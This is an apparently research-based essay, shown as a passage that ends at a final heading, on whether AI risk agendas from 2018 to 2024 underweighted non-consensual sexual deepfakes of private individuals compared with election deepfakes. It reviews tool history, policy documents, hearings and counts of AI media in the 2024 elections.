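# Why generative AI risk agendas underweighted sexual abuse and other harms to private individuals

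## What is being compared, and what would count as underweighting a harm?

Generative AI is software trained on existing material to produce new text, images, audio or video. It can produce deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered images, videos and recordings that realistically show a person doing or saying something they never did or said. Between roughly 2018 and 2024, governments, AI companies, researchers and journalists often treated election deception as the leading near-term danger of deepfakes. During the same years, people used the same tools to make sexual images of real women and girls without their consent.

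Joseph Cox, writing in Vice in 2019, described a panic about elections at a time when 96% of the deepfake videos that one security company had found were pornographic. Mahr (2026), in *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power*, similarly criticizes early scholarship for mostly treating deepfakes as a problem of misinformation, authenticity or privacy. This criticism can mean that nobody saw the abuse coming, that people saw it but ranked it too low, or that they ranked it properly but did little about it. These are separate claims, and evidence for one can be evidence against another.

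### From face-swaps to one photograph

The word "deepfake" began as a Reddit username, a blend of "deep learning" and "fake". In late 2017, this user posted pornographic videos made with software that put female celebrities' faces on performers' bodies. Timothy Anderson of Stanford University dates the Reddit forum for such videos to November 2 of that year. Vice's *Deepfakes Were Created As a Way to Own Women's Bodies* reports that by mid-January 2018 forum members had written FakeApp, which made the method easy to use. Reddit banned the forum later in 2018.

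Early face-swaps required hundreds of pictures of the target and days of computing. In June 2019 an anonymous programmer released DeepNude, which took one photograph of a clothed woman and returned a fake nude in about 30 seconds. The programmer had trained it on more than 10,000 nude photographs, all of women. Vice's *This Horrifying App Undresses a Photo of Any Woman* reports that when the app was tested on a picture of a man, it drew female genitals on him. The programmer withdrew DeepNude within days, having argued that anyone could do the same in Photoshop after a few hours of tutorials. That argument was partly fair, but DeepNude removed the need to learn Photoshop.

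Diffusion models, the image generators that came next, widened the choice of tools. Many are open-weight, so anyone can download and modify them, and a user can train a small add-on file that makes a general model reproduce one particular person. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable deepfake models. Making one takes as few as 20 photographs, according to *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026). Nudification tools, which are apps, sites or bots that turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude, are easier to use. *The Tools and Tolls of AI Nudification* (Gibson, Butler and colleagues, 2025) examined twenty such websites and found an average price of $0.64, against $87.50 for a custom video on the older forum Mr. Deepfakes. Comparing images with videos overstates the fall in price, but the websites clearly require less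 skill, because the customer just uploads a picture and clicks a button.

xAI removed another barrier in December 2025 when it added image editing to its chatbot, Grok. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, describe the older process as four steps: find a tool, collect pictures of the target, generate the fake in private, then post it somewhere. With Grok, a user on the social network X could reply to a woman's photograph with a request, and the result appeared in the public thread.

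Any judgement about priorities should account for these dates, because an official ranking risks in 2018 faced a smaller and narrower problem than one doing so in 2024. When fakes took skill and many pictures to make, celebrities were the practical targets. Cui and colleagues attribute the later spread to private people partly to the falling technical barrier.

### Consent and deception

Here, synthetic intimate imagery means AI-made sexual or nude depictions of a real person, created or shared without that person's consent. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) note in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* that researchers have not settled on a name for it. The literature uses "NSII", "NCII" and "deepfake porn", and the definition varies with the name. Fontana and colleagues include edits that put someone in a swimsuit or a tighter outfit, while Cui and colleagues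 first filter their images for sexually explicit content. Counts from different studies may therefore cover different kinds of images.

The wider category is image-based sexual abuse, which means making, sharing or threatening to share intimate images without consent, with or without AI. Its best-known older form is "revenge porn", in which a former partner posts a real intimate photograph. People have long faked such images too, first with darkroom composites and later with Photoshop. With AI, an abuser no longer needs a real intimate picture or much skill, so people can't protect themselves by never taking one. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) adds that an abuser can easily regenerate and alter a fake after a platform has removed it. The attorney Carrie Goldberg told Vice in 2019 that deepfakes escaped most state revenge-porn statutes because the nudity in them was not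 the victim's own.

When the person depicted is a child, consent is impossible and the image is child sexual abuse material (CSAM). *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) applies the term to any sexually explicit depiction of a child that someone creates or edits with AI. A nudified photograph of a schoolgirl can therefore appear in statistics on CSAM, on deepfakes and on image-based abuse.

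None of this harm requires anyone to believe the image is real. The philosopher Claire Benn argues in *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent* that a sexual image requires its own consent, separate from consent to the act. If two adults consent to sex and someone films them with a hidden camera, the filming wrongs them even though nothing was wrong with the sex. The image needs their consent because it is *of* them. Benn holds that an image can be of a person because she is recognisable in it or because someone made it from a photograph of her, and both can be true of a deepfake. Making a sexual deepfake of her without her consent therefore wrongs her, whether or not viewers believe it, although no sexual act took place.

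Most people seem to share the intuition. In *Deepfake Privacy*, Kugler and Pace (2021) asked a representative sample of US adults to judge various deepfake videos. Labelling the videos as fictional made the non-pornographic ones seem substantially less wrong, but not the pornographic ones. The survey measured public attitudes rather than injury to victims, but individual cases suggest the same. In 2018 someone circulated a fake pornographic video of the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub. Mahr writes that few people believed it, but that it still brought a torrent of sexual abuse and rape threats. *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), by the research organisation Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), lists public humiliation of the target among the common motives for requesting such images.

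Deception can make the harm worse, because an employer may take the picture for a real one and the victim may have to prove that it is fake. People also disagree about images that are never shared. McGlynn and Toparlak (2025), in *The 'new voyeurism'*, want the law to criminalise creating them, while some philosophers find private creation worrying but are not sure that it is always wrong in itself.

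An election deepfake, meaning one about candidates, voting or parties that circulates around an election, usually does harm by being believed. A voter who thinks a fake recording of a candidate is real might vote differently or stay home, but most of that effect disappears if the voter knows it is fake. Most US state laws on political deepfakes reflect this assumption by exempting material that carries a disclosure, according to Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019–Present*. A disclosure offers no comparable protection against the harm of sexual images. The paid version of DeepNude stamped the word "FAKE" in a corner of every picture, which did not help the women depicted.

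The two categories overlap in some cases. Mahr discusses sexual deepfakes of Kamala Harris and Giorgia Meloni, which many have read as attempts to discredit women in politics through sexual shame. A researcher could reasonably file such a video under elections or under sexual abuse. The distinction also matters when classifying general spending on "deepfakes". Detection software can indicate whether a picture is synthetic but, as Mahr points out, not whether the person in it consented. A grant for deepfake detection may help a victim prove that an image is false, but counting the whole grant as spending against sexual abuse would be a mistake.

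### How to read a risk agenda

A risk agenda is the set of harms that an institution chooses to study, test for, legislate against or fund work on, in order of priority. Institutions rarely publish that order, so outsiders have to infer it from their actions. One method from political science is to measure attention. For a 1993 book, Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones coded more than 22,000 media stories and 6,500 congressional hearings by topic and traced how attention to nuclear power, pesticides and other issues rose and fell, according to *The Comparative Agendas Project* (Baumgartner, Breunig and Grossman). *Comparative Studies of Policy Agendas* (Baumgartner, Green-Pedersen and Jones, 2006) argues that rising government attention signals a greater likelihood of serious policy change, though scholars had once suspected that it was mostly for show. Since attention doesn't guarantee change,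 there is reason to look past speeches and headlines to money, research and law.

Money is the most informative of these, because a funder cannot spend the same dollar on two problems. But funding can be hard to trace by how it is labelled. Gibson and colleagues credit two US National Science Foundation grants and a university technology-policy lab with supporting their work on nudification sites, and someone searching grant titles for "deepfake" or "sexual abuse" could easily miss such support. Companies' internal safety budgets are mostly not public.

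Published research is easier to count and to date. Researchers may have published few papers on a topic because they thought it unimportant, or because it was hard to study. Gibson and colleagues describe three difficulties: distressing material, the risk of adding to the abuse, and ethical problems that the usual review boards do not cover. Published studies can also misdirect later research. Cui and colleagues argue that earlier studies overlooked private victims because the images of them were scattered, circulated less widely and drew little public notice. A policymaker who relied on those studies would have overlooked the same victims.

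Laws show what a legislature acted on and when, but they are poor evidence of effort. By Ballotpedia's count, 46 US states had laws on sexually explicit deepfakes by January 2026, and 28 had laws on political ones. The higher count for sexual deepfakes is weak evidence that sexual abuse wasn't neglected, because some of the 46 states covered only children or only adults, and the totals don't show which kind of law came first. Enacted laws are also not always in force. California's AB 2839, on deceptive election content, took effect on September 17, 2024, but a federal judge blocked most of it two weeks later and all of it the following August.

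Even a law in force may change little. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied three websites around April 28, 2025, when the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a federal ban on publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones. Another site, Mr. Deepfakes, shut down within a week. They used other kinds of pornography on the same three sites to estimate how much synthetic sexual imagery users would have posted without these events. Actual activity stayed at or above the estimate on all three. The data end in September 2025 and cannot separate the effect of the vote from that of the shutdown, so the evidence about the Act is early, but it is enough to show that a law's passage should not be taken as evidence that the harm has fallen.

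The US Environmental Protection Agency provides a precedent for checking an institution's agenda against the risks it faces. In 1986 its head asked 75 of the agency's professionals to assess 31 environmental problems. According to the encyclopedia entry *Comparative Risk*, they concluded that the agency's priorities were "more closely aligned with public opinion than with our estimated risks". They did not treat every mismatch between priorities and risks as a mistake, since some problems might have posed little risk because the agency was working on them. The same could be true of election deepfakes.

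### Three claims inside one complaint

Each version of the complaint needs its own test, applied to a particular institution at a particular time.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody foresaw the harm | Forecasts and risk lists from before the abuse spread that leave it out | Dated warnings that describe it and that reached the people setting priorities |
| People foresaw it but ranked it low | Documents that name the abuse, alongside less money, less study or later laws than election deception received | Equal or greater effort, or a sound case at the time that election deception was the larger risk |
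| People ranked it fairly but did little | A prominent place in strategies and statutes, with weak enforcement and ignored reports | Funded enforcement, prosecutions, prompt removal of images |

The first claim is hard to sustain in its broadest form, because the earliest deepfakes to attract public notice were pornographic. A narrower version is still possible, since forecasters may have expected harm to film stars but not to classmates and colleagues. Some people did foresee that wider harm. When DeepNude appeared in 2019, the campaigner Katelyn Bowden told Vice that "now anyone could find themselves a victim of revenge porn". Her warning does not prove that ministries or AI companies recognised the risk, so the test has to examine what those institutions wrote and were told.

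The second claim is the hardest to settle, because "low" needs a comparison. Election deception could have been less common than sexual abuse and still have deserved a higher place, if a single success might have changed who governed a country. The comparison also depends heavily on whether one counts incidents, counts victims or measures severity. When deciding what to fund, a funder should consider how much of the harm the money could prevent as well as the size of the risk. A fair test uses what people could have known when they chose, so the absence of an election disaster does not by itself show that preparing for one was a mistake.

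Evidence for the third claim would be a gap between rules and conduct. Twitter, now X, was among the platforms that banned non-consensual deepfakes. In a 2024 audit that Fontana and colleagues describe, researchers reported non-consensual sexual content to X and saw no removals in three weeks, while reports based on copyright led to fast removals. The company evidently had a working removal process but did not use it for the reports of abuse. This is stronger evidence of inaction than a continuing flow of images, which can persist even when a platform or a police force is trying hard to stop it.

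## What harms were expected, and was sexual abuse among them?

Two long forecasts from 2018 discuss deepfakes. Both were written with the knowledge that the technique had started with pornography, but they draw different conclusions from that.

The earlier forecast, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), is mostly about hackers, drones and propaganda. It covers how people might misuse AI over the following five years. Its 26 authors came from universities, policy groups and companies, including OpenAI. The paper builds on a February 2017 workshop at Oxford for experts on AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism, held months before the first face-swaps appeared on Reddit. It sorts threats into three categories: digital security, such as automated phishing; physical security, such as drone attacks; and political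 security, such as mass surveillance and propaganda.

The paper discusses fabricated video under political security, using the example of a state leader who seems to make inflammatory remarks. Deepfake pornography, which emerged while the paper was being written, gets one paragraph at the end of that discussion. The paper cites this abuse as evidence of a different danger, treating the realism of some of the videos as an early sign that people would stop being able to believe their eyes. It notes that the videos on Reddit were clearly labeled as fictitious, and that bans by Reddit and pornography sites probably slowed the tool's spread. It doesn't mention the women in the videos or the question of consent.

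*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* defined malicious use broadly enough to cover sexual abuse, since it included anything intended to compromise the security of individuals, as well as of groups or societies. It also argued that AI would make attacks cheaper, so more people could carry them out, more often, and against targets that had not previously been worth the effort. Anonymity and psychological distance would make some people more willing to attack. The paper's examples are personalised phishing emails and drone strikes, but the same reasoning implies that face-swaps would spread from film stars to ordinary women. The omission is partly excusable because sexual face-swap videos were only a few months old when the forecast came out.

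The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron took the sexual use of deepfakes much more seriously in *Deep Fakes* (2018), which they posted as a draft that July and the *California Law Review* later published. They discussed harm to individuals and organisations first, then harm to society. In the first part, they described blackmailers who might use a fake to extort money or real nude pictures, and sexual images made for the maker's own gratification or to terrorise the person shown. They expected most victims to be female, as with cyberstalking and revenge porn. They also expected lasting damage to victims' careers, because employers search for applicants' names.

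By July 2018, two legal scholars had documented the abuse of private people, not only celebrities, and predicted more of it. *Deep Fakes* describes a Reddit user who wanted to make a pornographic video of an ex-girlfriend and had plenty of good photographs of her. It also describes a user of the chat service Discord who had already made one of a girl from his high school, using about 380 pictures from her Instagram and Facebook accounts.

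The article's survey of harms gives four paragraphs each to sexual deepfakes and elections. But elections are only one of nine headings on harm to society, which also include diplomacy, journalism and public safety, so societal harms take up far more space in total. The first hypothetical in the introduction is a fake video of a candidate released the day before a vote.

Chesney and Citron made two arguments for concern that don't depend on election deepfakes being common. The first is specific to elections, which they called decisional chokepoints because people have a short period to make a choice they cannot take back. A fake only has to be believed until the polls close, since proving it false the next morning doesn't change the result. They thought that well-timed fakes were "bound to tip an outcome sooner or later". The second is that once the public knows about deepfakes, dishonest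 people can dismiss genuine recordings as fake, an advantage for which Chesney and Citron coined the term "liar's dividend".

### Both warnings in one hearing

On June 13, 2019, Citron gave members of Congress the same warning about harm to individuals. The transcript of the House Intelligence Committee's *National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and "Deepfakes"* (2019) shows who took it up.

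The chairman, Adam Schiff, began with Russia's hacking of the 2016 presidential campaign and his fear at the time that forged documents would appear among the stolen ones. He played clips of a cloned voice, a face-swap of Senator Elizabeth Warren and other demonstrations, none of them sexual. He then asked members to imagine a fake video of a candidate taking a bribe, fake audio of two world leaders, and a troll farm that used AI to write false news. He wanted social media companies to have policies in place before the 2020 election, and he did not mention pornography in his opening statement.

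Citron, the third of four witnesses, said she would concentrate on "concrete harms in the here and the now". Her example was Rana Ayyub, whom people attacked after she published a provocative article in April 2018. A fake video of her reached millions of phones on the first day, and the next day people posted her home address and suggested she was available for sex. Ayyub could not work and stayed off online platforms for several months. Citron then described a fake that might ruin a company's stock-market listing, and left elections mostly to the next witness, Clint Watts of the Foreign Policy Research Institute.

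Watts named two dangers: the gradual subversion of democracy and sudden outbreaks of violence. He later proposed that social media companies first check anything that was spreading unusually fast, might set off violence, or concerned elected officials or public institutions. A fake nude of an office worker passed around among her colleagues would meet none of those criteria.

Two of the fourteen members who asked questions raised sexual abuse. Mike Quigley asked what could be done for individuals, giving revenge porn as an example. David Doermann, who had run a government research programme on detecting manipulated media, suggested a button that would let anyone check where a video came from, and told a story about verifying a photograph of a tornado. Citron pointed out that the button would not help a woman if a Google search for her name brought up a fake sex video and the platform refused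 to remove it.

Denny Heck asked whether the attack on Ayyub would have been a crime in the United States. Citron said it might count as cyberstalking, but that cyberstalking required repeated conduct by the same person. In a mob, one person posts the picture, another posts the address and a third posts the invitation, so whoever started it would probably escape prosecution. Heck then moved on to who should label deepfakes.

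The hearing is not a fair sample of what Congress as a whole cared about. The committee oversees the intelligence agencies, and a national security hearing was bound to focus more on Russia and elections than on revenge porn. But the hearing does show that the people in the room knew about such abuse. News coverage had the same emphasis as the committee. Before the hearing, The Hill's *House Intelligence panel to examine 'deepfake' videos in June* described deepfakes as a major disinformation threat ahead of the 2020 election. The Associated Press also emphasized elections in its headline, *'Deepfakes' called new election threat, with no easy fix* (2019).

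### OpenAI and GPT-2

Another witness that morning was Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, who co-wrote *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. OpenAI was then experimenting with holding back a model called GPT-2, a language model, which is a program that continues text one word at a time. In February 2019, OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* that it would release only a much smaller version because of "concerns about malicious applications".

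*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI's concerns that people would use GPT-2 to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abusive posts on social media. OpenAI therefore released four versions, from smallest to largest, over nine months and looked for misuse between releases. Cornell University studied whether people would fall for disinformation written by the model, and a centre at the Middlebury Institute studied how terrorists and extremists might use it. Two other universities worked on bias and on detecting the model's text. OpenAI's staff also monitored forums with a history of disinformation and hate campaigns, where they found people discussing misuse but no direct evidence of it.

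Sexual imagery is not among these reasons, but GPT-2 could not make images, so the omission means little. The reasons do include abuse of individuals, in the form of impersonation and automated harassment, and OpenAI consulted activists who worked on online abuse as well as disinformation. Solaiman and colleagues cite the deepfake app as an example of how an easy interface lets unskilled people do harm, and they call a similar interface for generating text a "substantial threat". They had understood how the abuse of women had spread, and they applied the lesson to spam and propaganda, which was reasonable in a report about a text generator. Still, Clark and Miles Brundage contributed to both this report and the 2018 forecast, and both documents treat pornographic deepfakes as a precedent for some other problem.

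### Rankings and declarations, 2020 to 2024

University College London ranked deepfakes as the worst AI-enabled crime in 2020. The exercise aimed to identify new criminal threats so that society could prepare for them, according to the Police Foundation's *AI enabled future crime* (2020). Matthew Caldwell and three colleagues collected about twenty possible crimes from research, news and fiction. They brought together 31 people from universities, industry, the police and government for two days to rank the crimes. The participants considered the harm to victims, the profit to the criminal, how achievable each crime was and how hard it would be to stop.

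The participants did not rank sexual abuse first, though the headline of University College London's *'Deepfakes' ranked as most serious AI crime threat* (2020) could suggest that they did. Their top category was audio and video impersonation, and the researchers' examples were a fraudster who poses as a couple's child on a video call and a fake meant to discredit a public figure. Sexual images had no category of their own. The closest was probably AI-assisted stalking, which was in the group of least concern. According to Help Net Security's *Ways AI could be used to facilitate crime*, the participants regarded stalking as extremely damaging to individuals but thought that it could not be carried out at scale.

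Scale, as the ranking used it, measures how many victims a single criminal can reach. That is sensible to consider, and one stalker may be able to pursue only a few people, but it misses harm done by many offenders with one victim each. If a thousand people each make a fake nude of a different classmate, there are a thousand victims even though no offender has more than one. This was no longer hypothetical when the ranking came out, because DeepNude had appeared a year earlier.

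In the following year, Laura Weidinger and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind published *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021). This was a taxonomy, or organised list, of risks, intended to guide action before problems occurred. It has six areas. As *The AI risk repository* (2024), a later review of many such lists, gives them, they are:

- discrimination, hate speech and exclusion
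- information hazards, such as leaks of private data
- misinformation harms
- malicious uses
- harms from human-computer interaction
- environmental and socioeconomic harms

Weidinger's taxonomy has no heading for sexual abuse or elections. Its subject was again text, so this omission alone is weak evidence of neglect. But the 2024 review started from this taxonomy to sort the risks of AI in general, partly because it and related papers were among the most cited that the reviewers had found. They revised the categories as they went along, but the first set came from a paper about language models. Weidinger and colleagues had added some risks from their own experience and expertise, which is normal for such work and means that the contents depend on who does it.

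President Joe Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023, warned of disinformation in its opening section. Further on, it told the Commerce Department to report on ways to prevent generative AI from producing child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. Two days later, the United States joined 27 other countries and the European Union in endorsing the Bletchley Declaration, issued at a British summit on AI safety. Its signatories expressed particular concern about cybersecurity, biotechnology, and AI making disinformation worse. They also mentioned deceptive content in general terms but did not name sexual abuse.

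The same government could therefore name the harm in one document and sign another without it, probably because the two had different scopes. Biden's order covered AI across the whole government, while the summit was about "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. People were making fake nudes with small, freely available image generators, so that harm was easy to leave out of the summit, however many people it affected.

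In January 2024, the World Economic Forum reported that the experts it surveys each year about threats to the world had ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk over the next two years. That category includes falsehoods made without AI. The Forum defines a global risk as one that would damage a significant share of the world's economy, population or natural resources, so the survey was not designed to pick up harm to individuals one at a time.

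At the Munich Security Conference in February, 20 technology companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X, signed an accord on the deceptive use of AI in that year's elections. They promised to work on detecting and labelling fake audio, video and images of candidates and election officials, and false information about how to vote. The omission of sexual abuse is unsurprising in an accord about elections, but the accord is evidence of what companies were willing to promise together and in public during a year with many national elections.

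### The people who had warned about it

Most of those who warned about sexual abuse had dealt with it before deepfakes existed. Noelle Martin, an Australian, was 18 when she discovered that strangers had put her face on pornographic pictures with older editing tools. She campaigned for a law against it, and in 2017 New South Wales made it a crime to share intimate images without consent, including altered ones. In work published that year, the British legal scholars Clare McGlynn and Erika Rackley also counted photoshopped sexual pictures as image-based sexual abuse. They saw the face-swaps on Reddit as a new way to commit a familiar kind of abuse.

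Journalists also noticed early. Samantha Cole reported on the Reddit videos for Vice in December 2017 and pointed out that all anybody needed was enough pictures of a face, which many people had already put online themselves. Ayyub published an account of what had happened to her in November 2018. Chesney and Citron cite the law professor Mary Anne Franks, who had observed that the technology would let the worst misogynist in the world do whatever he wanted.

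*Sexual Privacy*, Citron's 2019 article in the *Yale Law Journal*, made the most developed argument. It argued that control over one's body and intimate life is a distinct kind of privacy that deserves its own protection. On this view, hidden cameras, revenge porn, sexual extortion and deepfake sex videos are forms of the same problem. A legislator who accepted this could have justified protecting people from deepfakes by pointing to abuse that had already happened, without a forecast about AI.

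These warnings reached people with the power to act. Citron told the House committee that she had worked with technology companies for about ten years, particularly on non-consensual pornography, threats and stalking, and had advised Twitter and Facebook. She was also vice president of the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns against image-based abuse and was working with state and federal lawmakers. She and Franks were drafting a model law against harmful impersonations. Two of the largest platforms must therefore have known about the problem, though this doesn't show that her advice reached every ministry or AI laboratory.

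### How the news described the problem

In a discourse analysis published in 2020, Chandell Gosse and Jacquelyn Burkell, media researchers at Western University in Canada, examined how news articles about deepfakes defined the problem and what they presented as being at stake. They identified four descriptions: deepfakes are too easy to make and distribute, they create false beliefs, they undermine the political process, and they are non-consensual sexual content.

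Only the last of these is specifically about sexual abuse. Two of the others are about deception, and the remaining one, ease of production, could apply to either. Gosse and Burkell found that journalists did not emphasize the four equally, and they considered how this might affect public understanding. They also noted that people had already used the technology to make sexual images, while commentators feared that political misuse would come soon.

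This is useful evidence that the press did not simply miss the abuse, since it was one of the four standard ways of describing deepfakes. It is less useful for estimating how much of the coverage concerned abuse, because a discourse analysis identifies the ideas in a set of articles, and those ideas may not receive equal coverage. A reader might also see the sexual use mentioned in an article's second paragraph as the origin of the technology and still conclude that the real danger was political.

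### Foreseen, but often treated as a side issue

Some people foresaw the harm, and by July 2018 at the latest, some expected it to reach private women as well as film stars. That month, Chesney and Citron described the video of a former high-school classmate. Any institution surprised by such cases several years later had not been following the work of the people who studied them.

The claim that people foresaw the harm and ranked it low has more support, but the support is uneven. The documents about text generators, frontier models and elections are poor evidence, because there were other reasons to leave sexual images out of them. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* and the UCL ranking are better evidence, because both were broad enough to include the abuse and neither listed it separately. In the first, Brundage and colleagues knew of the example but still classed it under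 political security. *Deep Fakes* and Biden's executive order are evidence against the claim. *Deep Fakes* covers sexual exploitation before it covers elections, and the order named the abuse as something for the government to prevent.

Even the two strongest cases need some care, because forecasts describe things that have not happened yet, and the space they give a harm may not reflect its priority. In 2018, an election deepfake that changed a result was still hypothetical and needed explaining, while sexual deepfakes were already on Reddit and could be covered in a sentence. An author could spend ten pages on the first and still believe that the second deserved more money. The UCL exercise is harder to explain this way, because its participants were explicitly asked to rank threats, using criteria that included harm to victims.

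These documents contain almost no evidence about whether institutions ranked the abuse fairly and then did little about it. They record what people worried about and said they would do, but governments and companies could later keep or break those promises.

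## What did AI-made media do to elections from 2023 to 2026?

People used AI-made media in most of the countries that held national elections in 2024. This media made up a small share of the misleading material that fact-checkers and researchers examined, and nobody has shown that it changed a national result. The evidence is much better on its quantity than on its influence, because most researchers counted fakes and very few measured their effect on voters.

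### How much there was

The widest search was *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025), from the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific organisation based in Switzerland. It covered all 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024 and recorded 215 incidents involving generative AI, with at least one in 80% of the countries. Candidates and parties produced a quarter of the incidents and foreign actors a fifth, while almost half had no known source.

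Those 215 incidents include every political use of generative AI that the media reported, according to IPIE's (2025) press release, so some, such as voter targeting, were not deceptions. IPIE classed 69% of the incidents as harmful based on how reports portrayed them, without measuring their effects. CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* cites the total as "just 215" cases of deepfake disinformation, whereas IPIE took it as a sign that the technology was widely used. The average of about four incidents per country is compatible with either reading, because the total depends on how many journalists were looking and what they thought was worth a story.

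For the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Princeton University computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed every case in a tracker kept by the magazine WIRED and judged whether the person responsible had meant to deceive. They found no such intent in 39 of the 78 cases. Some were parodies, and some were chatbots getting a voter's question wrong. In Venezuela, journalists used AI avatars to present the news to avoid government retaliation. A Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters.

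Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that making the content in each of the 39 deceptive cases without AI, for instance by hiring a video editor or a voice actor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. One video in the tracker used a hired actor and no AI. They concluded that AI had not fundamentally changed political misinformation, which is fair for single fakes. But their estimate covers one copy of one fake, and a campaign that wanted hundreds of variations in several languages would have to spend much more without AI. They acknowledged that the tracker may have missed many cases, though a similar German Marshall Fund list that began four months earlier had only 133 entries.

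Other researchers measured AI's share of known misinformation, which is more informative than a total count. *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections* (Clegg, 2024) reports that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of all the misinformation that fact-checkers rated on Meta's platforms during that year's major elections, including those in the United States, India, Indonesia, Brazil and the European Union. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, published the percentage without the underlying numbers. The percentage may also understate AI's share of political misinformation, because it compares AI content on a few topics with misinformation on every topic.

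Still, *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) lists similar proportions from fact-checkers elsewhere. AI accounted for 1.35% of 1,695 fact-checks by the organisation Logically Facts, and one estimate for Bangladesh was 1.9%. In the United States, the News Literacy Project found AI in about 6% of the election misinformation it tracked. The most common trick there was taking a genuine picture or quotation out of context.

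Fact-checkers mostly see what people post in public or send to them, so studying private messages requires a different method. According to Simon and Altay, Kiran Garimella and Simon Chauchard studied 2 million WhatsApp messages in India and found AI-made content in fewer than two dozen of the 1,858 that had gone viral, or about 1%. For a separate working paper, *Generative AI and Political Discourse*, Garimella got access to encrypted messages by asking about 400 people in rural India to donate data from their WhatsApp groups. He then checked by hand roughly 2,000 items that the app had marked as "forwarded many times" between August and October 2023.

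Fewer than a dozen of those items were AI-made. They included pictures of a futuristic railway station passed off as a real Indian project, and a muscular monk delivering hate speech against Muslims. Garimella found no AI-written text, but noted that this might be because nobody can reliably recognise it. The volunteers were also a convenience sample. His result is decent evidence that AI images and videos rarely went viral in those groups, but poor evidence about text.

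The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, counted only cases of AI-made media that were both confirmed and viral. IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024) reports the institute's totals for June and July 2024 as 16 in the British general election and 11 in the French and European Parliament elections combined. The totals are small partly because the definition is strict. For France alone, researchers working with the German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP) found 14 cases in 482 news articles, but their count started in January and included uses such as parody.

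Different definitions explain an even larger gap between two worldwide figures. According to TechInformed, an earlier report by the Turing Institute found AI interference in only 19 of the 112 national elections since January 2023, or 17%. IPIE's figure was 80% of countries. A candidate who uses AI to translate a speech would count towards IPIE's figure but not the Turing Institute's.

The United States seems to have had more AI disinformation than Europe. Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections* (2024) reports that Turing Institute researchers found moderate volumes of viral AI disinformation in the US election, but "far higher" volumes than in the other elections they had studied. *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement* (Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues, 2026) covers 231 deepfakes about the US presidential election that were posted on social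 media between May and December 2024. The researchers started with 414 items from an academic database, fact-checking organisations and news alerts, then dropped those that had disappeared or fell outside the dates.

Users posted 149 of the 231 deepfakes on six days between August 14 and 20, around the opening of the Democratic convention. Postiglione and colleagues found that deepfakes tended to appear three or four days before major campaign events, but the correlation was weak, and this one week probably accounts for much of it. The busiest day, August 18, was the eve of the convention and four days before Kamala Harris accepted the nomination. Postiglione and colleagues date the opening to August 21, two days too late, which makes the fakes look further ahead of it than they were. Yet they recorded no deepfakes aimed at only one party in the week before Election Day, when Chesney and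 Citron had expected a fake to do the most damage. Some may have circulated in private groups, which the collection could not cover, but a fact-checker would probably have noticed a fake that reached millions of people that week.

### Slovakia, New Hampshire and Romania

People who think AI has already affected an election usually point to one of three cases. The first is Slovakia, where a fake recording suggesting that the pro-European candidate was committing electoral fraud went viral two days before the 2023 parliamentary election. That candidate lost to the pro-Russian Robert Fico. The case is very close to the scenario Chesney and Citron had described.

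But nobody knows how many people believed the recording, or how many of them changed their vote because of it. Simon and Altay point to other explanations for Fico's victory, including distrust of institutions and existing sympathy for Russia. They quote two researchers who argue that calling it the first election swung by deepfakes overlooks the public demand for what Fico was offering. This is a good reason not to credit the fake with the whole result, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect, because distrust of institutions would also lead some people to believe a recording about electoral fraud.

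Before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, voters received a phone call in which a cloned voice of President Joe Biden asked them not to vote. The Federal Communications Commission fined the man responsible $6 million. Carr and Köhler (2024), in *AI-pocalypse Now*, note that people quickly uncovered the deception. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the recording was the same for everyone, so a voice impersonator could have made it about as easily. They add that rules against such calls already existed.

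They also doubt that the call worked, since a voter would have had to believe that the president was phoning in person. That condition seems too strict, because campaigns often send recorded messages from politicians and a voter could have taken this for one of them. It is still unclear whether anyone stayed home because of the call.

Romania is the only one of the three countries where a court annulled an election. The Constitutional Court did so on December 6, 2024, after Călin Georgescu, a nationalist whom few had expected to do well, won the first round of the presidential election. The judges cited undeclared campaign funding and the opaque use of digital technology, including AI. But the intelligence documents the president had released two days earlier were mainly about TikTok, and described coordinated accounts, paid influencers and political videos without the labels election rules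 required.

A campaign can do all of that without generative AI. TikTok's recommendation system is AI in the broad sense, but it does not fabricate anything. AI tools may have helped to run accounts or write comments. A court can find a campaign unfair without working out how many votes it changed. The annulment is evidence that hidden online promotion can put an election in doubt, but not that deepfakes decided one, although people often list it with cases that supposedly show this.

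### Why a low count is not proof of no effect

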